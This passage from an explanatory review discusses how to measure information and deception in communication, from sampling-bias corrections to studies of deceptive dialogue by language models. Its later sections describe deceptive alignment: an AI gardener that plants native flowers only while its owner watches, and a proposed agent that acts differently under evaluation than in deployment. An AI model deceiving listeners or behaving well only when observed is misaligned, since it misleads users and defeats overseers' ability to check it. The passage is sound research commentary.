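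Neuroscientists know this problem well from estimating how much the firing of nerve cells reveals about what an animal perceives. Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* that the bias shrinks as the sample grows and increases with the number of states and messages. The bias arises because mutual information is one entropy minus another. *Information-theoretic analysis of realistic odor plumes* points out that each probability in the subtracted entropy is estimated from fewer observations, so the plug-in method underestimates that entropy by more.

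The simplest remedy is to subtract the expected bias. *History biases reveal novel dissociations between perceptual and metacognitive decision-making*, a study of visual judgements, uses the Miller–Madow formula for this:

bias ≈ (number of states − 1)(number of messages − 1) / (2N ln 2),

where N is the number of observations. For the auditor's 20 machines the formula gives 0.036 bits, which lowers the estimate from 0.029 to −0.007. A negative amount of information makes no sense, but the auditor can reasonably treat it as zero.

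Another remedy is to shuffle the records, so that each report belongs to a random machine, and recalculate. Any information that remains is due to chance. The study of visual judgements did this 1,000 times for each participant and accepted an estimate only if it exceeded 95% of the shuffled ones. This test can miss real information in small samples. Suppose the lenient inspector reports on 20 machines and passes nine of the ten sound ones and seven of the ten faulty ones, exactly matching the actual policy. The estimate of 0.047 bits is correct, but 58% of shuffles give at least as much. The auditor would need about 80 machines with the same pass rates to clear the 95% threshold. Researchers can also subtract the average of the shuffled estimates, but *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination* reports that this slightly underestimates the information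 when the true value is high.

A third method estimates the information from samples of different sizes, fits a curve to the estimates and reads off the value for an infinite sample. *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* explains that the usual curve holds only for large samples. For very small samples, the curve grows towards infinity, while the real estimate must stay finite.

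More elaborate estimators help when there are many possible messages. In a test in *Sample-Conditional Mixtures of Entropy Estimators for Short Sequences* (2026), with 256 symbols and 256 observations, the plug-in entropy was between 0.63 and 0.83 bits too low, while the Bayesian NSB method was wrong by about 0.1 bits. But *A Comparative Analysis of Discrete Entropy Estimators for Large-Alphabet Problems* found that the best method depends on the probability distribution, and an investigator with a small sample usually doesn't know that distribution.

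### Messages that never appeared in the sample

Small samples are a worse problem for the misinterpretation gap. Suppose an investigator estimates what a buyer expects of a careful inspector from ten faulty machines that careful inspectors handled. There is a 35% chance that none of the ten passed. The estimated probability of a "pass" is then zero, which makes the lenient inspector's estimated gap for faulty machines infinite instead of the correct 1.49 bits.

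The usual remedy is to add a small number to every count, as if each message had occurred slightly more often than it did. This removes the infinity, but the result then depends heavily on the number added:

| Added to each count | Estimated chance that a faulty machine passes | Estimated gap for faulty machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 1.67 bits |
| 0.5 | 4.5% | 2.26 bits |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 6.10 bits |

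Jensen-Shannon divergence requires no such choice. It gives 0.49 bits for the same sample, compared with 0.30 bits for the true policies. However, it does not measure how fast evidence accumulates against the assumed policy, and the equations that connect the gap to belief error do not hold for it.

The investigator could instead ask the buyer how many faulty machines in a hundred the inspector would pass. But a buyer who answers "none" may only mean "very few", and the formula treats those answers as infinitely different.

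### Turning free text into messages

An inspector who writes a paragraph about each machine may never write the same one twice. If the investigator counts each paragraph as a separate message, every message occurs with only one state, and the plug-in estimate of mutual information equals the entropy of the state. For ten sound and ten faulty machines this is 1 bit, even if the inspector wrote the paragraphs without looking at the machines. The investigator therefore has to group the messages or convert them into scores. By the data-processing inequality, grouping cannot add information and may lose some, so a crude grouping can make an informative sender look secretive.

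Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Truthful AI Advisors* when they tested eight language models as senders. In their game, from a 1982 paper by Crawford and Sobel, the state is a number between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to that number, while the sender wants the action to be higher by a fixed bias. In equilibrium, a biased sender can reveal only which of several intervals contains the number. With a bias of 0.12, for example, the sender can reveal at most whether it is above or below 0.26.

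The models revealed much more than this. The table gives the mutual information as a share of its maximum, averaged over seven models. (The researchers excluded the eighth, Llama-3.3-70B, because it broke the required format in 16% of its replies.)

| Sender's bias | Most informative equilibrium | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
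| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models typically stated the true number plus their bias. If a receiver knows this and subtracts the bias, the exaggeration gains the sender nothing, but a receiver who takes the statement literally chooses the action the sender wants. The mutual information is the same for both receivers, as it was for buyers of machines from the reversed inspector.

The decoding problem arose when the researchers told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has. Some replies gave an interval's endpoints, others its position in the list, such as "Interval 7", and others a single number. The planned decoder took the first number in each reply and treated all of these numbers as points on one scale. With a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact equilibrium intervals in 80% of its messages, yet the decoder's estimate of its information was 0.170 of the maximum, and nothing in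 the calculation indicated an error. A corrected decoder, which handled each format separately, gave 0.540, close to the equilibrium's 0.529.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues now recommend a check that needs no fitted decoder. They extracted each stated interval from the text and tested whether it was one of the equilibrium intervals and contained the true number. This works well for numbers but is harder to do for a conversation about a house. For conversations, *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, has auditors choose a set of reference facts and score the transcript against them. The transcript is evidence of what the system said or left out, but not of what is true.

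### Whether buyers can spot a deceitful seller

In *How private is private information?*, Belot and van de Ven (2016) recorded what the listener did, so they didn't have to decode speech. Half of their 310 laboratory participants were sellers. Each seller drew a red or black card, with equal chances, and had ten seconds face to face with a buyer to recommend "red" or "black". The buyer then chose a colour. The seller earned €20 if the buyer chose red, and the buyer earned €20 for choosing the colour of the card. Everyone knew these rules.

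In some sessions the product was only a card, and in others it was a holiday package, which gave the pair more to talk about. All participants played both with and without an extra 90 seconds for the buyer to question the seller. They played 20 rounds with no feedback until the end.

Nearly all sellers with a red card recommended red, and so did about 89% of those with a black card. The researchers measured buyers' ability to detect deceit as

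D = P(R|R) − P(R|B),

where P(R|R) is how often buyers chose red when the card was red, and P(R|B) is how often they chose red when it was black. D is 1 for buyers who are always right and 0 for buyers who guess. It is not affected by a general preference for red, because that raises both terms equally.

| Value of D | Card only | Holiday package |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.11 | 0.18 |
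| With 90 seconds of questions | 0.12 | 0.18 |

Overall, buyers chose red 61% of the time when the card was red and 46% when it was black. Some of this difference came from sellers who honestly recommended black. When sellers recommended red, the figures were 62% and 50%, so buyers had a limited ability to tell true recommendations from false ones. Questioning the seller made no clear difference, and the evidence that the holiday packages helped was weak. Buyers whose confidence was in the top quarter did better, with a difference of 19 percentage points.

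Differences in skill showed up more among sellers than among buyers. The number of times a seller got buyers to choose red in one half of the experiment correlated weakly with the number in the other half (0.235). For buyers' correct guesses, the correlation was 0.018.

D is related to the mutual information between the card and the purchase. Both are zero when buyers choose red equally often for either card. When buyers choose red about half of the time, the mutual information is approximately

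I ≈ D² / (2 ln 2) = 0.72 D² bits.

This gives about 0.016 bits overall. With some 3,000 purchases, the sampling bias is negligible. Because the information depends on the square of D, halving D cuts it to a quarter. Squaring also removes the sign, so buyers who were systematically wrong would have a negative D but positive mutual information.

The approximation fails when buyers choose one colour much more often than the other, and the two measures can then disagree about which buyers do better. A buyer who followed every recommendation would guess right 55.5% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the real buyers, so D would be 0.11 instead of 0.15. But this buyer's purchases would carry about 0.057 bits, more than three times as much as the real ones. A black purchase would be rare but would make it almost certain that the card was black, and near-certainty raises mutual information much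 more than it raises D.

Neither number isolates the seller's behaviour. A D of zero could mean that sellers revealed nothing or that buyers missed what they revealed. Buyers do seem to have missed evidence when sellers honestly recommended black. Only 81% of buyers followed the recommendation, although sellers with red cards almost never recommended black. Buyers' average confidence that the card was black was 7.3 out of 10. If we read that as a probability of 73%, their beliefs moved by 0.16 bits, when the evidence justified a move of nearly 1 bit.

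### Comparing a listener's beliefs with the truth

Researchers who study conversations between language models can question the listener after every remark. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, used this to define *belief misalignment*. Write φ for the list of true facts, with 1 for each that holds and 0 for each that does not, b₀ and bₙ for the listener's beliefs before and after the conversation, and n for the number of remarks the speaker made. Then

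belief misalignment = (|φ − bₙ| − |φ − b₀|) / n,

where each distance is the sum of the absolute errors over all the facts. A positive score means that the listener ended up further from the truth. This is close to net accuracy with the sign reversed, but it uses absolute errors instead of the logarithmic score.

In one example, a buyer starts out believing that a house has all five features under discussion, when it has three. The seller truthfully corrects both errors in three remarks, so the score is (0 − 2)/3 = −0.67. The buyer also changes their mind about other features, making six changes in all, so a measure of belief movement would rate this honest seller as highly deceptive. In another example, a support agent who is asked about a laptop's touchscreen praises the "responsive panel" but never says that the laptop has a touchscreen. The customer ends up believing that the laptop has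 a touchscreen, a light body and a long battery life, all of which it lacks. Counting false statements misses this deception, but measuring belief misalignment detects it.

The researchers generated about 24,000 dialogues with eight models, including versions of GPT, Llama, Gemma and Mistral. The speaker was selling a house, giving nutrition advice, asking for a charitable donation, or bargaining over books, hats and balls. Twenty people rated 60 of the dialogues for deceptiveness. Belief misalignment and the total change in beliefs, whose correlations with these ratings came up earlier, did best of five automatic measures:

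| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.788 |
| Total change in beliefs | 0.738 |
| Share of remarks judged deceptive | 0.672 |
| Share of remarks judged false | 0.609 |
| Average deceptiveness rating by a language model | 0.584 |

With only 60 dialogues, the 95% interval for the top figure runs from about 0.67 to 0.87, so the ranking of the top few measures is uncertain. The results still support measuring what happens to the listener as well as what the speaker says.

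The scores for particular models are harder to interpret because they were rescaled. Without any instruction to deceive, the average was 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, and scores in the house task ranged from 0.20 for Llama-3.1-70B to 0.67 for the version trained to follow instructions. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that models often deceive by default. But the raw scores in the house task generally ran from −1 to 0.5, so if the rescaling was linear, a score of 0.67 means no change in the accuracy of the buyer's beliefs. In that case, seven of the eight models left the buyer better informed on average, and the other made no difference. The paper's headline figure, that models deceive in about 26% of turns, matches a separate measure, the average share of remarks that a judging model called deceptive.

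The same problem affects the paper's main result on training. The researchers used reinforcement learning to penalise belief misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B. The trained model scored 0.11 in the house task, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version. They describe this as a 77.6% reduction in deception, but the percentage depends on where zero is set on the scale. The improvement looks real, though the trained model also did worse at the task, with an average reward of 0.40 instead of 0.53.

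Instructions to lie or be honest had inconsistent effects. In the house task, telling the larger instruction-tuned Llama to lie lowered its score from 0.68 to 0.47, while telling it to be honest raised the score to 0.75. The researchers suggest that models may resist the instruction to lie and overcorrect when told to be honest. The measure may also be unreliable here. The "beliefs" are a language model's guesses about what the listener thinks, and in the worked examples they are all 0 or 1, so a rise in the listener's confidence from 60% to 90% may not register. The researchers also acknowledge that the measure can count a speaker as deceptive when the listener has simply misunderstood, and can miss deception when the listener is too sceptical to believe anything.

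All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. Later work still emphasizes whole conversations. According to *HRGuard* (2026), the LH-Deception benchmark detected chains of deception across linked tasks that tests of single replies miss.

To separate lies from mistakes, an investigator also needs to know what the speaker believes. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) reports an attempt to find this out by asking models how likely their own answers were to be true. Each model saw its answer again in a new conversation, without the instructions that had produced it. Two models, Qwen and GLM, gave average probabilities of 0.16 to 0.56 for answers that the researchers had flagged as deceptive, and 0.77 to 0.81 for the others. This suggests that the flagged answers were not all sincere errors. But a model that deceives about other things could also deceive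 about its beliefs.

### Separating deception from a mistaken goal

The hidden state can also be an AI system's goal. In *deceptive alignment*, a system behaves well under observation so it can pursue a different goal later. In *goal drift*, a system openly pursues a goal that differs from the one its designers intended. Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, proposes distinguishing the two by where information is lost.

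Young illustrates this with two AI gardeners whose owners want native plants in a natural arrangement. One has come to equate beauty with symmetry and proudly plants imported tulips in hexagons. The other understands what the owner wants but prefers plain grass because it is easier to maintain. It plants native flowers whenever the owner visits and replaces them with grass afterwards.

Write G for the intended goal, A for the system's actual goal, B for its behaviour, and O for whether anyone is observing (1 if so, 0 if not). In goal drift, information is lost between the designer and the system, so I(G;A) is much smaller than the entropy of G. The behaviour still reveals the actual goal whether or not anyone is watching. In deceptive alignment, information is lost between the system's goal and its observed behaviour:

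I(A;B | O=1) ≪ I(A;B | O=0).

If we view deception as concealment, an agent's goal is the state and its behaviour is the message. Suppose half of a group of agents want ordinary items and half want secret ones. If they all collect ordinary items when observed but collect what they want when alone, their behaviour carries 0 bits about their goals when observed and 1 bit when alone. If they never hid their goals, their behaviour would carry 1 bit in both cases.

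Young proposes an experiment called the Cunning Collector. An agent in a grid world earns a reward for collecting ordinary items during evaluation and a much larger reward for collecting secret items during deployment. A cue shows the agent which mode it is in. Young predicts that a capable agent will switch between the two kinds of item, and that the switch will show up in the information measures. The paper describes only the design and reports no results.

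The design would need changes before it could test the proposal. A single agent's fixed goal has zero entropy, so the mutual information between goal and behaviour is zero whatever the agent does, and the experiment needs many agents with different goals. Young also plans to infer the agent's goal from its learned preferences in deployment, which practically guarantees that the inferred goal will match its behaviour there. Finally, an agent that collects whatever the current mode rewards need not be hiding anything, since it would behave the same way if it did not know anyone was observing it.

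Low mutual information is also an unreliable sign of goal drift. A system that always adopts the opposite of the intended goal would have the maximum I(G;A), for the same reason that the reversed inspector's reports are as informative as the careful one's.

### Whether a goal can be measured

Young acknowledges that a large model's goals cannot be accessed directly, and that real goals are complex and hierarchical, not single variables. Even O is uncertain, because the system's belief about whether someone is observing it is what matters, and that belief may be wrong. Young suggests starting with simple agents and later looking for evidence of goals inside a model.

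Internal evidence has limits too. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), researchers checked that a model could work out whether a customer was entitled to something, then used a technique that translates the model's intermediate calculations into words. The signal for "entitled" was similar under honest and deceptive instructions when the customer asked the question, but weaker under deceptive instructions when the model made its decision. The researchers warn against treating these readings as direct measures of belief or intention, or as the cause of the deceptive answer. A goal is probably harder to read than a customer's entitlement, because there is no customer record to check the reading against.

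An experimenter can instead assign a goal, as Strouse and colleagues did by rewarding their agents for reaching a particular corner. With a language model, the simplest way is to write the goal into the prompt. Hasani Balyani and colleagues told each model to maximise its own payoff in some prompts and to communicate honestly in others, but the amount of information in the messages hardly changed. The assigned goal and the goal that governs a model's behaviour may therefore be different variables, and the experimenter knows only the assigned one.
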